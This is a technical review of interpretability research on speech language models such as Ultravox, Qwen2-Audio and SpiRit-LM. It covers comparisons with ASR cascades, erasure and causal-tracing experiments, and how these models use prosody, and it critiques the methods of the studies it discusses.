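Here p_o is the share of items on which two systems agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned its labels at random in the same proportions. Suppose two systems each label 60 of 100 reviews positive and 40 negative, and agree on 80. By chance, both would label a review positive 0.6 × 0.6 of the time and negative 0.4 × 0.4 of the time, so p_e is 0.52. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.58.

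Ultravox and its matched cascade agreed with a kappa of 0.93 on news topics, 0.78 on commonsense and 0.75 on sentiment. With four equally common topics, a kappa of 0.93 means the same answer on about 95% of stories. As a ceiling, Billa measured agreement between two cascades with the same language model but different recognisers, a large and a small Whisper, and found kappas of 0.93 to 0.98. Ultravox's agreement with its cascade falls in that range on news topics but not on the other two tasks. On commonsense, Ultravox and its cascade did not differ significantly in accuracy, but a kappa of 0.78 over five options means they gave different answers to about 18% of the questions.

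When Ultravox and its cascade both answered incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time on news topics and 85% of the time on commonsense questions. In 81% of the shared errors on news, the transcript was correct, so the mistake came from the language model. For example, both systems classified a story about a partnership between Cisco and Microsoft as business, while the dataset labels it science and technology. Other shared errors began with the recogniser. In a question about a mountie, both systems misrecognised the word as "Amante", which removed the clue that the answer was in Canada.

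Billa compares the 96% with a chance rate of 33%, since a story has three possible wrong topics. That baseline is too low because models are more likely to choose some wrong topics than others. Two unrelated language models would probably both label the Cisco story "business". The better evidence is that speech models shared more wrong answers with matched cascades than with mismatched ones.

*Model Card for Ultravox* says the model was trained to match the frozen language model's outputs for text, which also makes the agreement less surprising. A high kappa confirms that this training worked, but the result may not hold for speech models trained in other ways.

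Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade, at 0.85 on news and 0.54 on sentiment. Billa concludes that Qwen2-Audio processes speech differently. However, some of the divergence may come from the language model, because the cascade may not have been a true match. Billa built the cascade on Qwen2-7B, while Chu and colleagues name the older Qwen-7B as the basis of Qwen2-Audio. They also trained the language model further on audio tasks and then on human preferences, so even the original Qwen-7B would not match it exactly. On sentiment, the cascade meant to match Qwen2-Audio agreed with it less than the mismatched one did (0.54 against 0.62).

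The agreement scores exclude the trivia questions because their answers are open-ended, so factual recall is the only text-sufficient skill in the study without an answer-by-answer comparison. Ultravox answered 37.5% of the trivia questions correctly and Qwen2-Audio 8.2%.

### Noise and human voices

The speech models behaved less like a cascade when Billa mixed several background talkers into the recordings. With the talkers as loud as the speaker, the cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points on tasks that can be solved from the transcript alone. The speech models lost between 5.9 and 12.7 points on sentiment and commonsense. Billa attributes the difference to the variety of audio in Whisper's training.

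*Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (Jung and Choi, 2026) found the reverse. It compared Qwen2.5-Omni with a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,500 spoken Korean questions about written passages. The two systems have roughly the same language model. With clean audio, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 76.1% of the questions correctly and the cascade 72.3%. In the heaviest noise, the gap grew to about ten points, 55.5% against 45.6%.

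A single wrong character can change the meaning of a Korean question. Whisper transcribed a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty as one about "the first dynasty", and a language model that receives only the transcript cannot detect the error. The two studies differ in language, type of noise and speech model, so either result may be specific to its setting. Jung and Choi tested only one speech model.

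*Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives examples of how a cascade and a speech model fail on noisy spoken commands. When Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", the cascade chose the wrong action, whereas the speech model often recovered the intended command in such cases. In another example, the speech model identified the right kind of request but replaced "rap" with "rock", while the cascade had a correct transcript and got the word right. A speech model that read its own exact transcript would be unlikely to swap two words that sound so different but are close in meaning.

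Synthetic voices can also distort the comparison. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) played recorded passages to Qwen2-Audio and to a cascade of a medium-sized Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B. They asked both systems written questions and told them they could say if the passage didn't contain the answer. The table shows how often each system made up an answer to the 126 questions that the passage didn't answer.

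| Passage read by | Qwen2-Audio | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic voice | 78.6% | 11.1% |
| Human readers | 72.2% | 65.9% |

With synthetic speech, the systems seem to behave completely differently. With human speech, they fail about equally often because the cascade's transcripts are worse. Billa's text-sufficient tasks use only synthetic speech, so the kappas might change with human recordings. It is hard to predict whether they would rise or fall, since two systems with similar failure rates don't necessarily fail on the same questions.

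A cascade is a poor model of many speech systems when the answer depends on the speaker's voice. Ultravox's kappa fell to 0.52 on emotions and 0.55 on sarcasm. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) found that eleven audio systems responded to cues in the voice that a words-only cascade missed.

### Where the text appears

Agreement between two systems doesn't show how either one works, so Billa also looked inside Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. The table gives the percentage of the transcript's characters that a trained probe recovered at each layer. It also gives the percentage of logit-lens tokens that appear anywhere in the transcript.

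| Layer | Probe, Ultravox | Probe, Qwen2-Audio | Lens, Ultravox | Lens, Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 50 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0 | 49 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 7 | 51 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 24 | 11 | 43 | 14.9 | 13.5 |
| 31 | 20 | 29 | 34.2 | 21.8 |

The two methods rank the models differently. The probe recovered more text from Qwen2-Audio at every layer in the table, but the lens found more in Ultravox at the end of the network. Billa's explanation is that Qwen2-Audio's encoder outputs something close to a transcript, like the recogniser in a cascade, while Ultravox's language model has to build up the text layer by layer.

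Both comparisons have technical problems. The probe can produce at most one character per vector, so it can recover at most about 43% of "The capital of Italy is" from Ultravox. Qwen2-Audio has about four times as many vectors, enough to cover the whole phrase.

Billa applied the lens only to the audio positions in Ultravox but to every position in Qwen2-Audio, on the understanding that Qwen2-Audio takes in audio through a separate attention mechanism. Chu and colleagues, however, describe only an encoder and a pooling layer for its audio input. If the audio vectors are in the same sequence as the written instructions, Billa's readings also covered the instructions, which would lower Qwen2-Audio's score.

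### Answering from the decoded text alone

If the text inside Ultravox contains the information needed to answer, another language model should be able to answer from it. Billa used the lens to read out the text at layer 31, then gave that text and the same prompt to a second copy of Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares how well the copy's answers and those of Ultravox's ordinary cascade agreed with Ultravox's in the same test.

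| Task | Kappa, decoded text | Kappa, Whisper transcript | Accuracy, decoded text | Accuracy, Ultravox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 0.943 | 0.933 | 88.1% | 86.7% |
| Sentiment | 0.141 | 0.737 | 51.3% | 84.2% |
| Commonsense | 0.253 | 0.800 | 33.1% | 66.9% |
| Emotion | 0.154 | 0.556 | 22.4% | 42.1% |

On news topics, the decoded text was as good as a real transcript, although only about a third of its tokens came from the recording. On sentiment, the second model did only slightly better than chance. Billa points out that layer 31 can't simply contain Ultravox's final answer in words, because the agreement would then be high on every task.

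This contrast probably arises because a few keywords, such as "football" or "stocks", are enough to identify a topic. One decoded passage read "the House of Commons in July", where the speaker had mentioned the House of Commons and 27 April 1992. A classifier can tell that the passage is about politics even though the date is wrong. Sentiment can depend on one small word, so if the lens recovers only "film" and "dull" from "The film is never dull", the review seems negative. Commonsense questions depend on how the things they mention relate to each other, which a few isolated words don't preserve.

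Billa did not score sentences with and without negation separately, so this explanation remains untested. Length may also matter, because news stories are usually longer than single sentences from film reviews. A reading that recovers a third of the tokens in a longer text is more likely to include a word that indicates the answer.

Ultravox itself judged sentiment correctly 84.2% of the time, so its hidden states must contain the negations and other small words that the decoded text lacks. The lens misses them, perhaps because the model stores them in a format that doesn't align with its output layer. Success on topics is weak evidence that the decoded text captures sentence meaning, since "The police arrested the suspect" and "The suspect arrested the police" are both about crime.

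The decoded text is unlikely to cause Ultravox's answers, given the layer it comes from, though Billa also argues that it does if it reproduces the model's behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so layer 31 is the last or the one before it. The position where the model writes its answer gets information from the audio positions through attention, and each layer can use only the previous layer's output. Text that becomes readable at layer 31 therefore has at most one layer left to affect the answer. This matches the patching experiment on Qwen3-Omni, in which restoring the last layers at the audio positions brought back none of the correct answers. The experiment with the second Llama shows what the decoded text is enough to produce, but not what Ultravox uses to answer.

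### Erasing the text

To test whether the models need the text, Billa removed it with a method from *LEACE* (2023). The method guarantees that after the edit no linear classifier can predict a chosen label from the vectors any better than a constant guess. *LEACE* proves that this holds exactly when the vectors for every label have the same average. For a vector x, the edit is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

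Here μ is the average of all the vectors. W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions that correlate with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

Suppose the vectors for "Rome" average (3, 1), those for "Milan" average (1, 1), and both words are equally common, so μ is (2, 1). If the vectors already vary equally in every direction, W changes nothing, and P keeps only the first number. A "Rome" vector of (3.5, 0.4) differs from μ by 1.5 in the first number, and subtracting that gives (2, 0.4). After the same step, every vector has 2 as its first number, and both words average (2, 1).

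Billa applied such edits at nine layers at once, in several versions. The "text" version used the first word of each utterance as the label and removed 159 directions. The others removed the directions that predict characters in sequence, character counts, or pitch and loudness. The control removed 159 random directions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Erased | Directions | Ultravox: news | Ultravox: sentiment | Ultravox: commonsense | Qwen2-Audio: news | Qwen2-Audio: sentiment | Qwen2-Audio: commonsense |
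|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 82.9 | 86.1 | 70.4 | 80.6 | 83.0 | 63.6 |
| First word ("text") | 159 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Character sequence | 49 | 9.0 | 63.8 | 44.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Character counts | 48 | 5.9 | 19.4 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 6.5 |
| Pitch and loudness | 2 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 75.1 | 79.1 | 57.1 |
| Random | 159 | 78.9 | 84.6 | 58.6 | 74.0 | 79.5 | 51.0 |
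| Guessing | | 25 | 50 | 20 | 25 | 50 | 20 |

Billa concludes that the models need their text representations to do the tasks, because erasing text destroyed accuracy and erasing random directions did not.

### Why zero is a suspicious score

A model that had lost the words of a review but still answered "positive" or "negative" would get about half the answers on the sentiment task right by guessing. To get all 1,000 wrong, it would have to identify the right answer each time and give the other one. More likely, both models stopped producing usable answers, perhaps writing gibberish or nothing at all, and the scoring counted this as wrong.

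Even the scores above chance are hard to interpret. When Billa erased the character sequence, Ultravox's accuracy on sentiment fell from 86.1% to 63.8%. The model may have understood the reviews less well, or it may have understood them as well as before but given no usable answer in about 26% of cases (74% of 86.1 is about 63.8). Reporting how many outputs were valid labels, and the accuracy on those alone, would distinguish the two.

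The set-up is likely to produce broken output because the edits stayed active while the model wrote its answer, so they affected its own words as well as the speech. A language model that can't distinguish one word from another can't write "positive", even if it has understood the speech. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which removed linguistic properties from a text model and measured the effect on its predictions, had this problem with one of its controls. Erasing the model's ability to tell arbitrary words apart caused a large drop in performance, but word prediction depends on that ability, so the drop was poor evidence about the property under study.

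Billa also departed from the erasure formula by leaving out the term μ, because the average came from audio positions and didn't suit the words that the model generates. With the term included, the model collapsed. Without it, the "Rome" vector in the example becomes (0, 0.4) instead of (2, 0.4). The words are still indistinguishable, but every vector ends up at 0 instead of 2 along that direction, so the edit is larger than necessary. Such shifts at nine layers and in 159 directions may be enough to break a model even if the deleted information was unimportant.

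The random control rules out the explanation that deleting any 159 directions at nine layers wrecks the model, but it does not match the text erasure in how much it removes. Ultravox's vectors have about 4,000 dimensions, so 159 random directions hold on average 4% of a vector's squared length, while the directions that best separate words probably hold more. Billa describes the control's effect on the text-sufficient tasks as negligible, citing news and sentiment, but on commonsense it lowered Ultravox's accuracy by 11.8 points and Qwen2-Audio's by 12.6. On emotion, it cut Ultravox's accuracy from 40.8% to 18.9%.

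A single random draw is also an unreliable baseline. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) kept only a few random dimensions of a text model's vectors and found that with three, the model sometimes matched the full model and sometimes did far worse. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), pushing a text model along a single random direction changed the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the strengths tested.

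The pitch and loudness row shows that deleting information can also damage performance on a task that doesn't depend on it. Erasing two directions lowered Ultravox's score by 15.7 points on sentiment and 19.6 on commonsense, more than erasing 159 random directions did. Neither task needs the voice, since both began as written text. Billa found that this erasure left the text in Ultravox readable, and suspects that on synthetic speech the probe may have picked up quirks of the synthesiser.

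As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication or rebuttal of the erasure experiments. Sternberg and colleagues cite the cascade comparison but caution that decoding text from a model doesn't establish that the model uses it. A repeat would be more convincing if it edited only the audio positions, not the model's own writing, and applied the same erasure to written questions. If the model also fails on those, the result reflects what any language model needs to read and write.

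Exchanging information would be a better test than deleting it, because the model would still be able to write. In a spoken question about Italy's capital, a researcher could replace the states that carry "Italy" with those for "Peru". If the answer changed from Rome to Lima, that would show that the model had used the exchanged states.

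## Where does a model hold the subject of a spoken sentence when it recalls a fact?

To swap the states that carry "Italy" for those that carry "Peru", a researcher has to know where those states are. Causal tracing locates them fairly well in written sentences. Few researchers have applied the method to speech, and the most direct attempt found a much weaker trace than in text.

### How a text model recalls a fact

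Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed this use of causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, a text model with 48 layers. Each layer adds two things to the hidden state h at a position. Attention (a) brings in information from that position and earlier ones, and a small feed-forward network, or MLP (m), then processes the position on its own:

h(new) = h(old) + a + m

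Causal tracing compares three runs of a model on a prompt such as "The capital of Italy is". The first run is clean, the second has noise added to the word vectors for "Italy", and the third has the same noise but with one hidden state restored to its value from the clean run. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's word vectors, and repeated the third run for every layer and position.

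The indirect effect is the part of the damage that one restored state undoes. The total effect is all of the damage:

TE = P(Rome | clean) − P(Rome | noise)

Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, divide the indirect effect by the total effect to get a recovery rate, which makes it easier to compare experiments where the noise does different amounts of damage. The numbers in this table are invented but follow the pattern Meng and colleagues found.

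| Run | P(Rome) | Indirect effect | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | | |
| Noise on "Italy" | 0.05 | | |
| "Italy" restored at layer 15 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 64% |
| "Italy" restored at layer 40 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 2% |
| "is" restored at layer 15 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 4% |
| "is" restored at layer 40 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 91% |

The table leaves out "The", "capital" and "of" because each position in a language model attends only to itself and earlier positions. Noise on "Italy" can't affect the positions before it, so restoring them changes nothing.

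Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring states at the last word of the prompt in the final layers also had a large effect, as expected, because the model computes its answer from that position. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention later copies them to the end of the sentence.

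The last token matters because many names take several tokens. In "Angela Merkel", only the final position can have taken in the whole name.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, filled in the steps by cutting connections instead of restoring states. They prevented the last position from attending to the subject in a few layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Cutting off the other words lowered it by 35–45%, mostly in earlier layers. For "The capital of Italy is", these results suggest the following sequence:

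1. Early layers, mainly their MLPs, add many facts about Italy to the state for "Italy".
2. The position of "is" takes in the relation, "capital of".
3. Attention at "is" uses the relation to extract "Rome" from the state for "Italy".

As evidence for the first step, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the states at the last subject token. For "Iron Man", the highest-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor".

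Later studies make it harder to say which layers or components recall a fact. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) found that most facts need several layers, often not adjacent, and that other sets of layers can usually do the same job. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models and found that attention in the earliest layers contributes more than MLPs in Qwen models, unlike in GPT and Llama models. The last subject token was important in all these families, but a result about a particular layer or component may hold for only one of them.

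### Repeating the experiment with speech

Modica and colleagues traced how SpiRit-LM, which is built on Llama 2, recalls facts from written and spoken prompts. An earlier thesis by two of them, Modica and Landin (2025), *Locating and interpreting factual association in Speech Language Models*, reports more of the numbers. They took about 1,000 factual prompts from the collection Meng and colleagues used, such as "Windows Media Player is developed by" and "Eavan Boland was born in", and converted them to speech with a synthesiser. A small version of the speech recogniser Whisper got 19% of the words in the spoken prompts wrong.

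Their forced aligner finds the subject's speech tokens in four steps:

1. A version of HuBERT trained to transcribe speech estimates, for each frame, how likely each letter is.
2. The program finds the most probable path through the known transcript, where each frame either stays on the current letter or moves to the next one.
3. It merges the letters into words, which gives each word a start and end time.
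4. It converts the times into token positions by multiplying by the number of tokens per second, rounding the start down and the end up.

At 25 tokens a second, a word that lasts from 1.0 to 1.4 seconds covers token positions 25 to 35.

The researchers then added noise to the subject's tokens, averaged the results over five random draws of the noise, and restored the hidden states one at a time. They also restored MLP and attention outputs separately, in groups of five neighbouring layers. For comparison with text, they combined the effects of the speech tokens that correspond to each written token.

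The main analysis used the 754 prompts that SpiRit-LM had completed correctly in writing. An answer counted as correct if it appeared within the first five tokens the model produced. A second analysis used 70 prompts that the model had completed correctly from speech.

| Model and input | Prompts | Average total effect of the noise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, text | 754 | 51.0 |
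| SpiRit-LM, text | 754 | 49.0 |
| SpiRit-LM, speech | the same 754 | 1.9 |
| SpiRit-LM, speech | 70 answered correctly from speech | 16.9 |

With written prompts, SpiRit-LM behaved almost exactly like Llama 2. The strongest effects were at the last subject token, especially in the middle-layer MLPs, and at the end of the prompt in the upper layers. Training on speech had left this mechanism intact. With spoken prompts, the effects were much smaller and more spread out, but still visible around the subject in the MLP and attention outputs.

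Modica and colleagues conclude that text triggers factual recall much more readily than speech does, and that the recall mechanism carries over only partly to speech.

### Why the spoken trace is weak

Much of the drop across the 754 prompts probably comes from how the researchers chose them. SpiRit-LM completed 73.9% of the written prompts correctly but only 11.0% of the spoken ones, and it gave the right answer to a spoken prompt an average probability of 1.8%. Noise could therefore remove little probability, which left little for a restored state to recover. The small effects on these prompts mainly show that SpiRit-LM seldom recalls the fact from speech, and they provide little information about where it holds the subject when it does.

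The 70 prompts are a fairer test. Noise on the subject caused a drop of 16.9 points, close to the 18.6 points in GPT-2 XL, so the model was clearly using the subject. But the effect of any single state was tiny. The colour scales of the published heat maps are logarithmic, with labels from −3 to −1 for text and −8.5 to −7 for these spoken prompts. If they are natural logarithms, the strongest spoken states recovered about 0.1 points, or roughly 0.5% of the damage, while even the lowest label for text corresponds to about 5 points. The researchers left out the marker that tells SpiRit-LM to answer in text, which had a strong effect in their example but contains nothing about the subject.

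A likely reason is that a spoken subject covers many tokens, though this is an inference and not one of the researchers' own explanations. The prompts averaged 63 speech tokens but only 10 text tokens. "Italy" is one written token and up to ten spoken ones, so repairing one spoken token can leave up to nine noisy ones, which can still affect later positions. Modica and Landin mention that the longer sequences take more computation. Combining the effects over a word may weaken the trace further. If one token of ten had an indirect effect of 0.20 and the rest had none, the word's average would be 0.02.

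The researchers suggest that the aligner may have put the noise in the wrong place. They checked the alignments by hand, but converting seconds to token positions may add a separate error. The conversion assumes a constant number of tokens per second, whereas SpiRit-LM normally merges repeated tokens. If merging removed five of the first 25 tokens, for example, "Italy" would occupy positions 20 to 30, but the noise would cover positions 25 to 35, missing half of the word and damaging whatever follows it. Listening to the aligned audio would not reveal this error. The published formulas don't account for merging, although the code may.

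Speech recognition errors could explain many wrong answers, especially because the subject of a fact is often a name, and names are hard to recognise. But they can't easily explain the weak trace on the 70 prompts, because the model usually must have identified the subject to answer those correctly.

Modica and Landin also suggest that random noise may disturb speech tokens in unnatural ways, and that the tokens may not retain enough meaning. They also offer a hypothesis from Xiang and colleagues' work, that spoken and written vectors still differ in length after their directions align. Evidence from another model weighs against length as the cause. In *Repairing Speech Access After Text Updates with Frozen Affine Fields* (2026), Hsu, Wang and colleagues gave a spoken question's state in Qwen2.5-Omni the direction of the written question's state, and exact answers rose from 22.4% to 49.3%.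 Giving it the same length left them at 22.4%.

SpiRit-LM might also recall facts from speech by a different route than from text. Modica and Landin think it doesn't, because the spoken effects, like the written ones, centre on the last subject token. But the spoken pattern is faint on the 754 prompts, where the labels for the hidden states run only from −8.8 to −8.2, so the strongest effects are less than twice the weakest. On the 70 prompts, the strongest effects are between four and five times the weakest, but 70 facts in one synthetic voice and one model are too few to rule out another route.

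### Facts that a model knows but can't reach by voice

Hsu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni on 14,267 written questions and answers from PopQA, a dataset of facts about people, places and works. Afterwards it answered 91.9% of the questions correctly when they were written and 15.2% when a synthetic voice asked them. The model had learned most of the facts but usually failed to retrieve them when the question was spoken.

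The model's hidden states for spoken questions must still have contained information about the subject or the answer. For 600 questions, the researchers took the hidden state at the end of the spoken version and subtracted the average for speech. They did the same for the written versions, using the average for text, and then looked for the written state most similar to each spoken one. It came from the same question 50.3% of the time. PopQA has only 16 kinds of relation, such as a person's occupation, so states with information about only the relation would match correctly at most about 3% of the time.

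Adding one learned vector to a single hidden state also raised the share of exact answers on 201 test questions from 21.9% to 60.2%. The vector was the same for every question, so it couldn't contain each subject's name, and the spoken questions must already have supplied much of what the model needed. Part of the gain could come from pushing the model towards common answers in the dataset, since the researchers trained the vector on correct answers to other questions.

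These results concern the end of the question and don't show where the model first assembles the subject. In Qwen2.5-Omni, at least, part of the difficulty seems to be using information that has already reached the end of the question.

### Tracing facts in Qwen2-Audio

Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026) report the closest parallel to the SpiRit-LM study in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*. They synthesised prompts from the same collection and from CounterFact, another set of facts. They kept only the prompts that Qwen2-Audio completed correctly, 250 from the first set and 100 from the second, which avoids the problem with the 754 prompts. They added noise to the subject's frames at the start of the audio encoder, and restored nine neighbouring layers at a time.

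Restoring states had strong effects in the late encoder layers, around 25 to 31 on CounterFact, and in the language model, where MLPs in the middle layers had the largest effects. Within the subject, the first word mattered most, followed by the last. Chung and colleagues conclude that the encoder and the language model store factual knowledge jointly.

The results for the encoder have a simpler explanation than fact storage. The noise enters at the bottom of the encoder, so repairing a late encoder layer keeps much of the damage from reaching the language model. A large effect there means that information identifying the subject passes through those frames. It is not evidence that the encoder stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Fact storage isn't needed to explain the importance of the first word either. Unlike a language model, the encoder lets each frame take in later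 frames, so the vectors for the first word can contain information about the rest of the name.

Editing experiments provide a second kind of evidence. The researchers changed the weights of one or two layers so that the model would respond to a spoken prompt about the capital of France with "Lyon". They scored each edit out of 100 by averaging three measures: whether the model preferred the new answer, whether it still did so when they reworded the prompt, and whether its answers about similar facts stayed the same. The unedited model scored 29.1. Editing one encoder layer raised the score to 71.4, one language-model layer to 64.1, and one of each to 77.6.

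An edit to the encoder could work by changing how the language model identifies the subject, without changing any stored fact. Chung and colleagues also tested how well tracing predicts the best place to edit, but only on the three highest-ranked layers for each word. A fair test would include layers where tracing found little effect. Hochman and colleagues point out that in text models, the best layers for editing a fact often differ from the layers where tracing locates it.

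The language-model results are closer to the pattern in text, but they are hard to compare with SpiRit-LM's. Qwen2-Audio contains a Qwen model, and Choe and colleagues found that Qwen models rely on early attention to recall facts from text. The middle-layer MLP result in Qwen2-Audio could be due to speech, the older Qwen version in that model, or restoring nine layers at once.

Chen and colleagues traced how five audio models, including Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, identify the kind of animal, the speaker's emotion and gender, and the language in a recording. They replaced the whole recording with silence and restored states only at the positions of the written question. In all five models, restoring the state at the last token before the answer had the largest effect. In the Qwen models, this effect stayed near zero until about layer 18, then rose sharply. Information from audio therefore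 gathers at the final position much as information from text does. The study didn't test recall of facts about a subject, so it doesn't show what happens at the spoken word "Italy".

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better test would start with prompts that the model completes correctly in both writing and speech. Modica and colleagues suggest PopQA for future work, and even a 5% success rate on it would leave about 700 questions. Researchers would add noise to the whole subject, then restore either one speech token, the subject's last word, or the whole subject at every layer, and report recovery rates.

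Restoring the entire subject at the input would undo all the damage, because noise was added only to the subject. Deeper in the network, attention spreads the damage to later words, so restoring the subject alone should eventually stop helping. Speech and text can be usefully compared by how quickly recovery falls with depth.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The subject is spread over many tokens | One token recovers little, but the whole subject recovers about as much as in text, layer by layer |
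| The noise is in the wrong place | Moving the noise a few tokens earlier or later increases the total effect |
| The model uses another route | Recovery from the whole subject fades at a different depth than in text, or blocking attention to the subject has little effect on the answer |
| The model fails to build up the subject's state | Copying in the state from the written subject brings back the answer |

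To test whether speech fails to build up the subject's state, a researcher could copy the middle-layer state for the written word "Italy" into the last speech token of "Italy", leaving the rest of the spoken sentence unchanged. This would be most informative on prompts that the model answers correctly when they are written but not when they are spoken. If "Rome" became likely, the later steps of recall would work from speech, and the problem would lie in the state that speech had produced. It would also help to check whether the logit lens finds "Italy" at the subject's tokens, since Sternberg and colleagues found only a correlation between readable words and factual accuracy.

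A researcher can also test the effect of spreading the subject over many tokens with text alone, by writing it as separate letters, "I t a l y". If the number of tokens matters, the trace from any single token should weaken. The unusual spelling may also make recall harder, so the researcher would again keep only prompts that the model completes correctly.

Replacing the states for "Italy" with those for "Peru" avoids random noise, and doing it one range of layers at a time would show where the answer changes to Lima. Hochman and colleagues do this in text with pairs of names that have the same number of tokens. In speech, the researcher would have to choose names of equal duration or have the synthesiser stretch one to match. The test also needs a control, because copying many positions at once can change answers in unexpected ways, as *Represented but Ignored* (2026) found when patching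 whole sequences in audio models. Copying the states for "Italy" from another recording of the same sentence should leave the answer at Rome.

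## Do models use what the voice adds to the words?

A speaker can change what a sentence means without changing its words, by varying pitch, loudness and timing, which linguists call prosody. In "I didn't say she stole the money", stress on "I" implies that someone else said so, stress on "she" that someone else stole it, and stress on "money" that she stole something else. "He is on the lilo" (an air bed) is a statement if the pitch falls at the end and a question if it rises. "I'm fine" is reassuring in a cheerful voice and a complaint in an angry one, and a sarcastic "Great work" means that the work was bad.

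A model that answered only from an internal transcript would treat the versions of each sentence alike, apart from a possible question mark.

### Which word the speaker stresses

For *StressTest* (Yosha, Maimon and Adi, 2025), an actor recorded sentences with the stress on different words. For each recording, a model chooses between two written interpretations, so guessing is right half the time.

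| System | Input | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human listeners | Recording | 92.6 |
| GPT-4o | Correct transcript with stressed words marked | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o in a cascade | Transcript and stress marks from a separate program | 83.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Recording | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Recording | 64.6 |
| Qwen-7B | Correct transcript with stressed words marked | 61.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Recording | 53.2 |

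Five of the eight existing speech models in the test, including Qwen2-Audio, scored below 57%. One possible cause is that the underlying language model is poor at working out what stress implies. Qwen-7B, the text model Qwen2-Audio was built on, scored only 61.4% when the stressed words were marked in the text.

Qwen2-Audio also failed to use information about stress that its encoder supplied. Yosha and colleagues froze the encoder and trained the model further on about 17,000 synthetic recordings. Its accuracy rose to 78.4%, and its F1 score for naming the stressed words rose from 33.1 to 85.9, so the frozen encoder's output must have contained much of what the model needed. Training the encoder as well, and adding some of the model's original tasks, raised accuracy to 86.2%. The result was similar on a second set of recordings with four other speakers.

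Self-supervised encoders also represent emphasis without special training. *Emphasis Sensitivity in Speech Representations* (2025) compares neutral and emphasised versions of the same words and reports that emphasis shifts the vectors in a consistent way, along only a few dimensions.

### Following the tone of voice through four models

When a speech language model gives a wrong answer about tone, the encoder may have lost the tone, the language model may have represented the wrong category, or it may have represented the right one and still answered wrongly. In *Represented but Ignored*, Linkai Peng and Baorian Nuchged looked for all three failures in Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-Multimodal, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio.

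The experiments used recordings in which the words stay the same, or nearly the same, while the delivery changes. In IViE, 72 British speakers read three short sentences as statements and as questions. In CREMA-D and VESUS, actors speak fixed sentences in happy, sad, angry and neutral voices.

The researchers checked each stage in turn:

1. They trained a linear probe on the vectors that enter the language model.
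2. They applied the logit lens at the position where the model writes its answer, and compared the scores of words such as "question" and "statement".
3. They compared the model's answers to the recording with its answers to a transcript, and to a transcript with a written cue such as "(asking a question)".

The last comparison gives a recovery score, where each term is the share of cases the model identifies correctly:

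recovery = (recording − transcript) / (transcript with cue − transcript)

On an additional set of emotional recordings, for instance, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.159 from the transcript, 0.371 from the recording and 0.970 with the cue. Compared with the transcript, the recording raised the score by 0.212 and the cue raised it by 0.811, so the recovery is 26%.

At the first stage, the three models with Whisper-type encoders kept the tone. Probes distinguished questions from statements 71–81% of the time, compared with 51–55% for untrained versions of the same encoders. They identified the four VESUS emotions 69–72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the untrained versions. Phi-4-Multimodal, which has a different kind of encoder, kept the intonation of questions but lost the emotions. Its probe scored 42% on VESUS, no better than the untrained version.

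At the second stage, the lens separated the categories well in eight of the eleven combinations of model and recordings. The exceptions were Phi-4-Multimodal on both emotion sets and Qwen2.5-Omni on VESUS. The models' answers recovered less than the lens did. The table gives the recovery scores in per cent.

| Model | Question or statement | Emotion, CREMA-D | Emotion, VESUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36 | 48 | 24 |
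| Phi-4-Multimodal | 31 | 23 | 16 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30 | 92 | 43 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0 | excluded (in its training data) | 59 |

Peng and Nuchged conclude that in seven of the eleven combinations the model represents the tone but underuses it. In the clearest case, DeSTA2.5-Audio's hidden states separated questions from statements perfectly, yet the model answered "statement" for every recording.

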